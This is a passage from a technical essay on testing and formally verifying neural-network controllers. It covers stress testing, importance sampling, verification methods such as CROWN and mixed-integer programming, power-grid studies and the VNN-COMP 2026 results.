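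A variant of the method compares two systems, which would suit a newly retrained controller. Two simulators run in parallel from the same seeds, and the program earns its reward when only the new system fails. Starting from 2,700 encounters, the researchers found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision. With the roles reversed, they found 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, had one. The 28 occurred partly because ACAS X alerts pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

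### Failures that a better controller would have avoided

A search for poor performance can easily end in conditions in which every controller would fail, such as a demand of 150 MW in the battery example. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) avoid this in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* by searching for the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable performance. They used their system, REGUARD, to test three learned controllers for computer networks: Pensieve, which sets the quality of streamed video; Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

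REGUARD uses a reinforcement-learning program to vary network conditions over time, within limits that the operator considers realistic. It runs the learned controller and a set of reference methods under identical conditions, and rewards the program for widening the performance gap between the controller and the best reference method. In the scenarios it found, the controllers performed 43 to 64 percent worse than a reference method. The average gap for Sage, one of the controllers, was 63.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent under normal conditions. In one scenario, on a fast link that occasionally dropped packets, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than that of BBR, a conventional method.

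Hè and colleagues prove a guarantee about the scenario that the search returns. If $G(x)$ is the regret in scenario $x$, and $\tilde x$ is the scenario found, then

$$G(\tilde x)\ \ge\ \max_{x\in X} G(x)-\varepsilon-\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the search missed the best result available to it, and $\delta$ allows for the difference between the reference methods and a true optimum. The engineers therefore know that the worst case is at least as bad as the one they found. A performance floor requires the opposite, a limit that the worst case cannot exceed. The inequality would provide one if anybody knew $\varepsilon$, but a search that overlooks a bad scenario gives no sign of having done so.

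For example, suppose a search on the battery network gets no further than 138 MW. If the performance measure penalises only megawatts above the line's limit, the search finds a shortfall of 1.5 MW. The worst shortfall is then at least 1.5 MW, but that figure is not a ceiling, because the shortfall at 140 MW is 2.5 MW. The same thing happened with real software on Park, where the strongest competing search found a gap less than a sixth as large as the one REGUARD found.

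REGUARD also turns its findings into simple rules that adjust the controller's action when measurements resemble those that preceded a failure. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gap, and further rounds of searching and rule-making brought the rest close to normal levels. This is a substantial improvement for the kinds of scenarios the search can find, but the remaining gap is only the largest one found, and the search may have missed larger ones.

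### Correcting for deliberately difficult tests

Engineers can estimate a failure rate from difficult conditions if they correct for how much more often those conditions occur in the test than in use. Importance sampling makes the correction with weights. Suppose that conditions occur in use with probability density $P(x)$, and that engineers draw their $n$ test conditions from another density $q(x)$, which favours difficult ones. The estimated failure probability is then

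$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[J(x_i)<\gamma]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one if the run fails and zero otherwise. If a condition is a thousand times more common in the test than in use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every condition that can both occur and cause a failure.

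In the battery example, the engineers could draw 1,000 simulated hours from the peak range of 120 to 140 MW alone. That range covers 0.004 percent of real hours, so every weight is 0.00004. About a quarter of the runs will overload the line, and a quarter of 0.00004 is 1 in 100,000, the correct rate. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.25}{0.25\times 1000}}\approx 5.5\%$$

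Random hours from the whole decade would give the same precision only after about 33 million of them, or 3,800 years of operation.

An even better test would draw only hours above 135 MW. Every run would then fail and have the same weight, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But engineers would need to know the failure rate already to calculate that weight. Practical methods therefore learn a good $q$ from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method starts with a lenient definition of failure, fits $q$ to the runs that meet it, and repeats with stricter definitions until it reaches the real one.

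The weights also require a correct $P$. The figure of 0.004 percent was an assumption, and if peak hours were twice as common, the true failure rate would be twice the estimate. More runs would not reveal this mistake, just as they would not reveal an error in the simulator.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a very small probability into larger ones that are easy to measure. Engineers choose a series of performance levels that descend to the floor, and multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next:

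$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(J<L_k\mid J<L_{k-1}\big),\qquad \infty=L_0>L_1>\dots>L_K=\gamma$$

Researchers can produce rare failures in stages by setting a series of falling performance levels, the last of which marks failure. They start with a batch of ordinary runs and record the share that falls below the first level. They keep only those runs, copy them, and vary the copies at random in a way that preserves the natural mix of conditions below that level. They then record the share of copies that falls below the second level, and repeat the process for each remaining level. A failure probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five stages, each with a probability of one in ten. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage would estimate the failure probability to within 21 percent (one standard error). Direct sampling would need 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

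The method works only if performance worsens gradually on the way to a failure. The battery network's margin, however, is exactly 5 MW at every demand from 95 to 125 MW. Runs at 96 and 124 MW look equally close to an overload, so selecting the worst runs doesn't raise the demand. Adaptive stress testing has the same difficulty if $d$ is the margin. Engineers could use demand to define the stages instead, since half of the hours above 120 MW are also above 130 MW and half of those are above 135 MW, but they would have to suspect that high demand was the problem.

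Sinha and colleagues replace the hard cut-offs between stages with gradual ones in a method they call neural bridge sampling. At stage $k$, a run that stays above the floor has its natural frequency multiplied by

$$\exp\big(-\beta_k\,(J(x)-\gamma)\big)$$

while a failing run keeps its natural frequency. The constant $\beta_k$ starts at zero and rises, so safe runs gradually disappear. Because the change is smooth, the method can follow the gradient of $J$, which shows how a small change in conditions would lower performance most quickly. The gradient has to come from the simulator or from an approximation of it, and on the battery network's flat stretch it is zero.

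The method also uses a normalizing flow, a type of generative model (a neural network that produces new examples similar to its training data). The flow learns a reversible mapping between the conditions at each stage and a standard bell-shaped distribution, which makes it easier to compare one stage with the next. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can reuse the trained flows to propose conditions for importance sampling, anywhere from normal operation to failure. Flows suit this because they also give the probability density of each condition they generate, which is needed to calculate the weight $P/q$. A generative model that doesn't give this density can propose failures for study but cannot by itself estimate how often they occur.

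### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

The most striking reductions in how much testing is needed come from work on vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave like the human drivers in recorded data, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash then receives an importance-sampling weight, calculated by dividing each manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability in the test and multiplying these ratios over all time steps.

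Such a network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The researchers therefore deleted the moments when a crash was not imminent and joined the rest, which is the "dense" part of the method. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5 percent of complete runs and 99.3 percent of time steps. The same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on the full data.

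The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
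| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the last two rows, a real car running open-source driving software drove on a physical track while a simulator added virtual vehicles around it. The counts exclude the virtual vehicles' earlier training in digital copies of the tracks.

The researchers checked the result for the 400-metre highway directly by running 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. The crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed with the weighted results. At the rate they reported, those tests produced only about 37 crashes, which is enough to confirm the overall rate, but a type of crash that made up a twentieth of the total would have appeared about twice. Nobody can make the same check on a track, since it would take more than 20 million drives. The tests varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so they provide no evidence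 about rain or snow.

In one failed version of the method, the network collected its training data by following its own latest behaviour. The crash rate rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test environment underestimated how often the car crashed. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed behaviour instead.

### How a precise estimate can miss most failures

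An importance-sampling estimate can have a small error margin even when it is far too low. Suppose that in 3 out of every 100,000 hours, the battery is empty after a long cold spell while demand is between 100 and 120 MW, so the line overloads. The true failure rate is then 4 in 100,000. Engineers who draw their 1,000 hours only from the peak range, with a charged battery, will still report 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of 5.5 percent. The error margin measures how much the result would vary if they repeated the same test, and none of the repetitions would include an empty battery.

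Drawing a few runs from ordinary hours satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps. If 1 percent of the 1,000 runs are drawn this way, the chance that at least one of those roughly ten runs has both an empty battery and an overload is about 1 in 3,300. Almost every team would again report 1 in 100,000. A team that did draw such an hour would give it a weight of 100 and report a failure rate of one in ten. The average over all teams would be correct, but no single team could rely on its result.

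Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in a simple mathematical case. A system fails if a bell-curve variable with mean zero and standard deviation one is far above or far below zero, but the engineers draw their tests around the upper failure point only. If the system fails above 4 and below −3, for example, the true failure probability is about 1 in 720. The tests will give an estimate of about 1 in 32,000, because a draw centred on 4 has a chance of roughly one in a trillion of landing below −3. The measured error does not reveal the underestimate.

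In an experiment with two separate failure regions and 30,000 runs, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50 percent, while reporting an error below 5 percent for most settings. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 percent. A cross-entropy method that could represent two regions did well, but its designers had to allow for the second region in advance, and nobody knows how many regions a real controller has.

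### An upper bound and what it assumes

Arief and colleagues deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. Their method, Deep-PrAE, treats a condition as safe only if the tests and a geometric assumption together rule out a failure there. They assume that if a condition causes a failure, any condition at least as extreme in every respect does too, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. So if a run passes, any condition that is milder in every respect is also safe.

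The method first uses any search technique to collect runs near the boundary between passing and failing. When a run passes, the method treats all milder conditions as safe, and it counts everything not shown to be safe as a possible failure. The resulting failure region has a very jagged edge, which makes it inefficient to sample, so the method uses a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and adjusts that boundary until no possible failure lies on the safe side. An optimisation program then finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged failure region, and importance sampling draws from around all of these points. If the neural network is poor, the bound is too cautious but still valid.

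In the experiment with two regions, the upper and lower bounds always contained the true value. In a second experiment, an automated car followed a human driver whose speed varied at random. Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below $10^{-8}$, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling.

The bound is valid only if the geometric assumption is true. It is true for the battery network, which overloads the line at every demand above 135 MW and never below it. It would still be true if the engineers added the battery's state of charge as an input, because an emptier battery is never an advantage. But training does not guarantee this behavior. A different network might overload the line between 126 and 130 MW but not at 132 MW. A single successful test at 132 MW would then cause the whole faulty range to be counted as safe, and the upper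 bound could be too low. The car in the second experiment used a formula-based driver model, not a learned controller, and Arief and colleagues describe even that task only as close to monotone. Their theory also assumes that the inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, although they expect it to extend to mixtures of these and to other distributions without heavy tails.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst observed run

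The methods above all need a simulator that can produce the failure. Extreme value theory instead extrapolates from the worst observed outcomes to worse ones that nobody has seen, and hydrologists have long used it to set the height of flood defences. Let $Y$ be a quantity that is bad when it is high, such as demand or the overload on a line, and let $u$ be a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which $Y$ exceeds $u$ approximately follows a single formula:

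$$\Pr(Y>u+y\mid Y>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a worst possible value. If $\xi$ is zero, the probability of larger values falls off exponentially, and if $\xi$ is positive, the probability falls off more slowly.

The extrapolation is reasonable if many independent observations exceed the threshold, the climate and the plant are not changing, and the same mechanism produces both the observed extremes and the larger ones. Independence usually requires using one value per cold snap instead of one per hour. Many observations are needed because a small error in $\xi$ causes a large error in the extrapolated level. With 100 values above the threshold and an estimate of $\xi=0$, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. The level exceeded by one in a thousand of the values above the threshold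 is then 6.9$\sigma$ above it, but would be 3.7$\sigma$ above it if $\xi$ were two standard errors lower and 14.9$\sigma$ if $\xi$ were two standard errors higher.

A learned controller may well violate the requirement that the same process continues beyond the recorded data. If the operator's records stop at a demand of 125 MW, the battery network's worst observed margin is 5 MW, which occurred in many different hours. Any curve that fits those margins will put the worst possible margin at about 5 MW, because the data do not show the kink at 125 MW. Records from above the kink would fit the formula perfectly, with $\xi=-1$ and a correct worst margin of −2.5 MW, but ten years of operation provide fewer than three such hours, all from the same peak.

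Extrapolating demand or temperature is safer than extrapolating the controller's performance. Demand and temperature don't depend on what the network learned, so a gap in the training data cannot cause an abrupt change in either. Engineers can run the actual network in simulation at each extrapolated level of demand, and the first run above 135 MW would show the overload.

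## Can a bound be proved for every input a network may receive?

Running the network at chosen levels of demand leaves the levels in between untested. Neural network verification covers all of them at once because a trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier is a program that takes this formula, a set $X$ of permitted inputs and a claim, such as "the margin is never below zero", and tries to prove without sampling that the claim holds for every input in $X$. A successful proof is a worst-case guarantee over $X$.

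The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the claim holds everywhere in $X$. "Refuted" means the verifier found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or used too coarse a method to decide. A sound verifier never returns "proved" for a false claim, and a complete one always reaches "proved" or "refuted" if it has enough time. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can give engineers a false guarantee, while an incomplete one may only leave them without a guarantee.

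### Pushing a whole range through the network

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in the calculation with the lowest and highest value it could take. In the battery example, demand from 120 to 140 MW puts the output of the network's first unit between 25 and 45, and that of the second between 0 and 15. The second unit counts negatively, at half weight, so the battery supplies at least $25-0.5\times15=17.5$ MW. The margin is then at least

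$$100-140+17.5=-22.5\ \text{MW}$$

This bound is sound, but the true minimum is −2.5 MW. The method combines the first unit's output at a demand of 120 MW with the second unit's output at a demand of 140 MW, although demand cannot be at both levels at once.

Splitting the demand range tightens the bound. From 120 to 125 MW the second unit is off, and interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least zero. From 125 to 140 MW it gives a margin of at least −17.5 MW, so this one split raises the overall bound by 5 MW. Above 125 MW, the bound for each piece is too low by the width of the piece. To get within 0.1 MW of the true minimum, the verifier has to cut the top of the range into pieces 0.1 MW wide. That takes almost no time when demand is the only input, but on a grid with 99 loads, just halving the range of each load produces $2^{99}$ pieces.

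### Replacing each kink with straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the same input. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses each unit between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network to the output. When a unit is always on or always off over the range, no approximation is necessary. In the battery network, the first unit is always on, so its output is exactly $d-95$. The second unit has its kink at 125 MW, but over the whole range its output lies below the straight line that joins its two end values:

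$$\max(0,\ d-125)\ \le\ 0.75\,(d-120)\qquad\text{for } 120\le d\le140$$

Substituting this into the margin gives

$$100-d+(d-95)-0.5\max(0,\ d-125)\ \ge\ 5-0.375\,(d-120)$$

The right-hand side is lowest at 140 MW, where it equals −2.5 MW. This is the exact answer, and the verifier finds it without splitting the range. The bound improves mostly because the two $d$ terms cancel here, whereas interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

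The bound therefore proves a floor of −2.5 MW. A floor of zero is false, because running the network at 140 MW, where the bound is lowest, produces an actual overload. The network would have passed tests at every level up to 135 MW. The proof lets engineers find the overload without suspecting the kink, provided they included demand up to 140 MW in $X$.

The relaxation is not always exact. Suppose that engineers retrain the network and it gains a third unit, $+\max(0,\ d-130)$, which brings the margin back up at high demand. Between 120 and 135 MW, the true minimum is now 2.5 MW, at a demand of 130 MW, and the engineers want to prove a floor of 2 MW. Because the third unit raises the margin, the verifier needs a line below it. Any line $\alpha(d-130)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, which gives

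$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ 5-\tfrac13(d-120)+\alpha(d-130)$$

With $\alpha=0$ the bound is zero, and with $\alpha=1$ it is −5 MW. The best choice, $\alpha=\tfrac13$, gives 1.67 MW. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope automatically, but even that slope gives a bound below 2 MW here. The claim is true, so no counterexample exists, but the bound is too loose to prove it and the verdict is unknown.

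### Searching the combinations of on and off

An exact method has to deal with the kinks themselves. Each unit is either off, in which case it outputs zero, or on, in which case it passes on its input. A mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent this choice with a variable $b$ that is 0 or 1. If a unit has input $z$, which always lies between $z_{\min}<0$ and $z_{\max}>0$, and output $h$, then

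$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z_{\max}\,b,\qquad h\le z-z_{\min}(1-b)$$

With $b=0$, the first and third conditions force $h$ to be zero, and the second allows only inputs that are zero or negative. With $b=1$, the second and fourth conditions force $h$ to equal $z$. Together, the four straight-line conditions reproduce the kink exactly. For the second unit of the original battery network, $z_{\min}$ is −5 and $z_{\max}$ is 15. Minimising the margin with a solver gives 5 MW with $b=0$ and −2.5 MW with $b=1$, and shows that the minimum occurs at a demand of 140 MW.

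A network with $N$ undecided units has up to $2^N$ such combinations. Branch and bound avoids examining most of them. The verifier first computes a bound for all of $X$ that is quick to compute. If that bound does not prove the claim, the verifier picks one undecided unit, splits the problem into a case with the unit off and a case with it on, and bounds each case. It discards every case in which the claim is proved and keeps splitting the others.

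For the retrained battery network, one split on the third unit is enough to prove the 2 MW floor. Below 130 MW that unit is off, and the relaxation gives a margin of at least 2.5 MW. Above 130 MW every unit is on, so the network is a straight-line formula and the bound is exactly 2.5 MW. In general, once the verifier has determined whether each unit is on or off, it no longer needs to approximate, so the method is complete for networks of this type. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and no known method is fast on every network.

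The variant β-CROWN combines this splitting with fast linear bounds on graphics processors, and GenBaB extends it to curved functions such as the products in power-flow equations. Giraud and colleagues use the whole family under the name αβ-CROWN. Such a verifier can only check whether a given limit holds, so they search for the worst violation by repeatedly halving an interval. For the battery network, the search might start by testing whether the overload is always at most 20 MW, and continue with 10, 5 and 2.5 MW, all of which the verifier can prove. It refutes 1.25 MW with a counterexample at 140 MW, and the search ends with a bound of 2.5 MW. If a check runs out of time, the search treats the smaller value as unproved and keeps the larger one. The final figure is therefore always a valid ceiling on the violation, but it may be far above the true maximum.

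### Optimal power flow

Electricity grids provide the most developed application of these methods to infrastructure. Optimal power flow is the technical name for the calculation that Giraud and colleagues' networks imitate, which finds the cheapest generator settings within a grid's physical limits. In its simplified form, known as DC optimal power flow, it is

$$\min_{p,\theta}\ c^{\top}p\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_g\,p-M_d\,d=B\,\theta,\quad |B_{\text{line}}\,\theta|\le f^{\max},\quad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max}$$

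Here $p$ lists the generators' outputs, $c$ their costs and $d$ the loads. The matrices $M_g$ and $M_d$ assign generators and loads to the grid's nodes, and the voltage angles $\theta$ determine the flow on each line. The equation sets power in equal to power out at every node, and the inequalities limit the lines and generators.

The full AC version also includes the size of the voltage at each node, as well as reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid and helps hold voltages up. Flows then depend on products of voltages, which makes the equations nonlinear and the problem much harder to solve. Operators have to solve it more and more often as wind and solar output varies, so researchers train networks to predict the generator settings directly from the loads. In Giraud and colleagues' experiments, the fastest networks were between 6,780 and 60,397 times as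 fast as a conventional solver. But a network that imitates the solver may violate the limits that the solver enforces.

### Worst cases that 100,000 samples missed

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied the mixed-integer method to the DC version on seven test grids of 9 to 300 nodes. Each load could vary separately between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. They used networks with three layers of 50 units and set 80 percent of the connection weights to zero to make the proofs easier. They compared the worst violation among all 100,000 training and test samples with the worst the solver could find anywhere in the permitted region. The table gives averages over five trained networks for four of the grids.

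| Grid | Generator limit exceeded, samples (MW) | Generator limit exceeded, solver (MW) | Line limit exceeded, samples (MW) | Line limit exceeded, solver (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 nodes | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 nodes | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the solver's worst cases were up to one order of magnitude larger than the sampled ones. In the detailed results, they were 6.7 times as large on average, but 32.7 times as large for lines on the 118-node grid. The generator violation on that grid was nearly 1,000 MW, or 23.5 percent of the grid's maximum load. The method also proved that none of the networks for the 57-node grid would overload a line, which no amount of sampling could have proved.

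The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted region. When the researchers narrowed the range of loads at both ends, to between 68 and 92 percent of their maximum, the worst violations on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Random samples rarely put every load near its limit at once. Venzke and colleagues therefore recommend training a network on a wider region than the one in which it will operate. This is practical and requires little extra effort. In the battery example, it would mean training on demand well above 140 MW.

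In about half of the cases, the largest generator violation occurred at the generator that balances the grid. This generator makes up the difference between total demand and the output of all the others, and the network does not set its output directly. When the network makes many small errors in the same direction at the other generators, those errors add up at this one.

They also bounded the network's regret, the extra cost of its decisions compared with the true optimum, for every input in the region. To do so, they extended the mixed-integer program with the mathematical conditions for an optimal solution. On the five smaller grids, the bounds ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percent of the cost at full load. On the two largest, the solver did not finish within three hours. A low cost does not show that a network is safe, because a network can save money by breaking limits. The 118-node grid had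 the smallest bound on extra cost, 1.6 percent, but also had a line overload of 511 MW.

One shortcut weakens these results as proofs. To reduce the number of on-off variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off in the 100,000 samples, 56.5 percent of all units. But a unit that never switched in the samples may still switch somewhere in the region. In the battery network, for example, if the samples stop at 125 MW, the second unit is off in all of them, and a program that fixes it as off will wrongly report a worst margin of 5 MW. The true worst cases on these grids could therefore be larger than the table shows. The main finding still holds, because the solver's worst cases are already far beyond the sampled ones.

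### Training a network to have a better floor

Giraud and colleagues took on the AC version, and used verification during training as well as after it. CROWN's bounds are smooth enough for the training algorithm to work out how a small change in the network's constants would improve them. The researchers therefore added the bounds to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}+\Lambda\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\nu_{c,n}$$

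where $\nu_{c,n}$ is the bound on the worst violation of limit $n$ of type $c$ anywhere in the permitted region, $N_c$ is the number of limits of that type, and $\Lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. An ordinary penalty reacts only to violations in the training samples, whereas this one reacts to violations that no sample contains.

One of the two trained designs, a power network, predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the voltages and flows. Because the solver works by trial and correction, the verifier cannot analyze it, and proofs can cover only what the network predicts directly. The other design, a voltage network, predicts the voltage at every node, and fixed formulas give all the other quantities. Proofs can therefore cover every limit, but the formulas can amplify small voltage errors. On a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01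 times the nominal value can become a current error of 50 times the reference current.

For the power networks, the penalty lowered the bound on the worst breach of a generator's active-power limit by 45 to 89 percent. These bounds still ranged from 1.14 per unit on the 118-node grid to 16.5 on the 300-node grid. The bound on generator voltages fell to zero on the 118-node grid and to at most 0.1 on the others.

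The voltage networks improved far more, mainly because their bounds under ordinary training were so poor. The table shows their results, with power and voltage again in multiples of the reference values.

| Grid | Active power: bound after ordinary training | Active power: bound after training with the penalty | Active power: worst of 5,000 samples, with the penalty | Voltage: bound after training with the penalty |
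|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 68.89 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 118 nodes | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.48 | 0.38 |
| 300 nodes | 171.85 | 17.20 | 3.70 | 0.37 |
| 793 nodes | 3,820 | 4.66 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the sampled value and the bound. On the two smaller grids, the gap is small enough to be informative. For example, the worst breach on the 118-node grid must be between 1.48 and 2.32. The figures for ordinary training are much less informative. On the 793-node grid, the bound on voltage before the penalty was 53 times the nominal voltage, which reflects the looseness of the method and its 300-second time limit more than the network's behaviour.

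For the largest grid, the remaining bounds are still too high for operation. The voltage could be up to 35 percent outside its permitted band, which would be a serious emergency, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound might have to be lower before widespread use. Reactive power could still exceed a generator's limit by 6.72 per unit. Line overloads disappeared completely only on the 57-node grid. The researchers call these results the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size, meaning that there is a proved maximum for how far each limit can be violated, although the networks may still exceed the limits.

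They argue that the generator violations are less serious than they look, because a simple rule can clip an instruction that is outside the generator's range. Clipping does bring the instruction within range, but if it makes one generator produce less than the network instructed, another has to produce more, and the voltages and flows are no longer those covered by the proof. Clipping is an operation with kinks, so a verifier could include it in the proof, and the bounds on lines and voltages would then apply to the system as it runs, with clipping.

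The penalty averages over all limits of a type, so the bound can stay high for a few generators while it falls for most. On the 118-node grid, the bound fell below 0.5 percent of capacity for more than 70 percent of the generator limits, but one generator stayed at 10.83 percent. Ordinary accuracy also fell slightly. On the 793-node grid, the average match between power delivered and power demanded at each load fell from 89.5 to 84.9 percent. Training took 42 percent longer, about 28 hours instead of 20.

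### A region that ends at normal full load

These guarantees apply only to loads between 60 and 100 percent of their nominal values, on a grid with all lines in service. Venzke and colleagues used almost the same region, leaving out higher loads because the DC problem then often had no solution without cutting off customers, which they regarded as abnormal. That is a sensible way to study a method, but the proofs don't cover a severe cold snap that pushes demand above its nominal peak or an ice storm that brings down a line.

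The only other input regions Giraud and colleagues tested were smaller ones inside the original. They raised the lower limit and reduced the upper one step by step until the two met at 80 percent of nominal load. For the power networks, nearly all of the proved bounds on violations shrank to almost nothing. The largest that remained, for active power on the 300-node grid, was 5 percent of its original size. For the voltage networks, substantial bounds remained even in very small regions. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that connect voltages to power, which keep the bounds loose however small the region becomes. The experiment therefore supports the advice to train on a wide region and operate in a narrower one, at least for power networks. It provides no evidence about loads above 100 percent.

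Each proof also covers only a single decision. Accounting for how fast a generator can change its output, or whether a battery will be empty an hour later, requires a proof about the controller and the plant together.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence on the limits of current tools comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 questions in the main track. For each question, a tool had a limited time to prove or refute a claim about a network over a set of inputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 questions (93.8 percent), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 92.1 percent. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

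The largest network had 138 million parameters (adjustable constants), more than a hundred times as many as any network in the grid studies, and the winner proved all 18 claims about it. Those claims were about small changes to photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner decided only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Difficulty depends heavily on how many units can switch within the permitted set of inputs and on how curved the network's functions are. A guarantee for a grid controller must cover a wide set of inputs, so results for tiny changes to an image may not apply.

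The competition includes its own AC power-flow problem, with networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. The winner settled 68 of the 69 claims, proving 62 and refuting six. The claims cover only load variations around one known workable pattern, a much narrower region than the one Giraud and colleagues studied. The designers had chosen the limits so that a simple search would find no violations, but violations existed for the six refuted claims.

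The overall 93.8 percent depends on which questions were included, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on an engineer's own problem. Almost a third of the questions concern small text-classification networks of about 4,000 parameters, and the winner decided every one. Without those questions, its share is 90.9 percent. Several other sets leave out questions that were too easy or include some that were known to be hard. On one deliberately difficult set of image networks, the winner decided 38 of 60 questions.

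### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about a network usually treats it as a formula in exact arithmetic. But the computer running the controller rounds every intermediate result, often to about seven significant digits, and the output can even depend on the order in which it adds numbers. For example, SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$ that some networks use in place of the on-off rule, never decreases as $x$ grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases, so a proof that relies on this property may not hold for the program in use.

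Rounding to 32 bits has a trivial effect on the battery network, changing a number near 130 MW by at most about 8 watts. But a floor of exactly zero up to 135 MW leaves no margin at the top of the range, so rounding could put the line a few watts over its limit. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly higher floor than they need.

Rounding errors can be much more damaging in a network designed to exploit them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The result matters for an operator who buys a controller from a supplier it cannot fully trust, but it does not show how often an ordinary trained network would go wrong, because these networks were built as attacks.

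Some tools already account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, keeps its bounds valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can round its own calculations safely and still prove a bound only for the network's exact formula, while the deployed program computes slightly different values. Verifying the deployed code would close this gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

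Rounding also complicates refutations. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same claim could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output met its conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that had proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because the recomputed output contains rounding errors too.

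Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming faults. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. Agate, an early-stage tool, received 955 because of a fault that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, and the winner received one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. For a safety claim, false proofs are the main danger, since a bad counterexample is only a false alarm.

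False proofs are also the hardest to catch, because usually nobody knows the right answer, and the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This check can be weak. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and may report a claim as proved when it finds none, a method its author describes as unsound. It reported 204 claims as proved and received only two penalties of any kind. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, while the winner reported 123. The designers had removed most of the false claims they could find from this set, so a tool that answered "proved" every time could get the same score as ACT, though ACT's result may be a real advance. ACT received ten penalties on other sets.

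Test questions with known answers are a better check. One set in the competition consists of logic puzzles with known solutions, translated into small networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains claims with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winner received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT received eight. Common file formats also help. Until 2026, each tool read the claims with its own software, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted.

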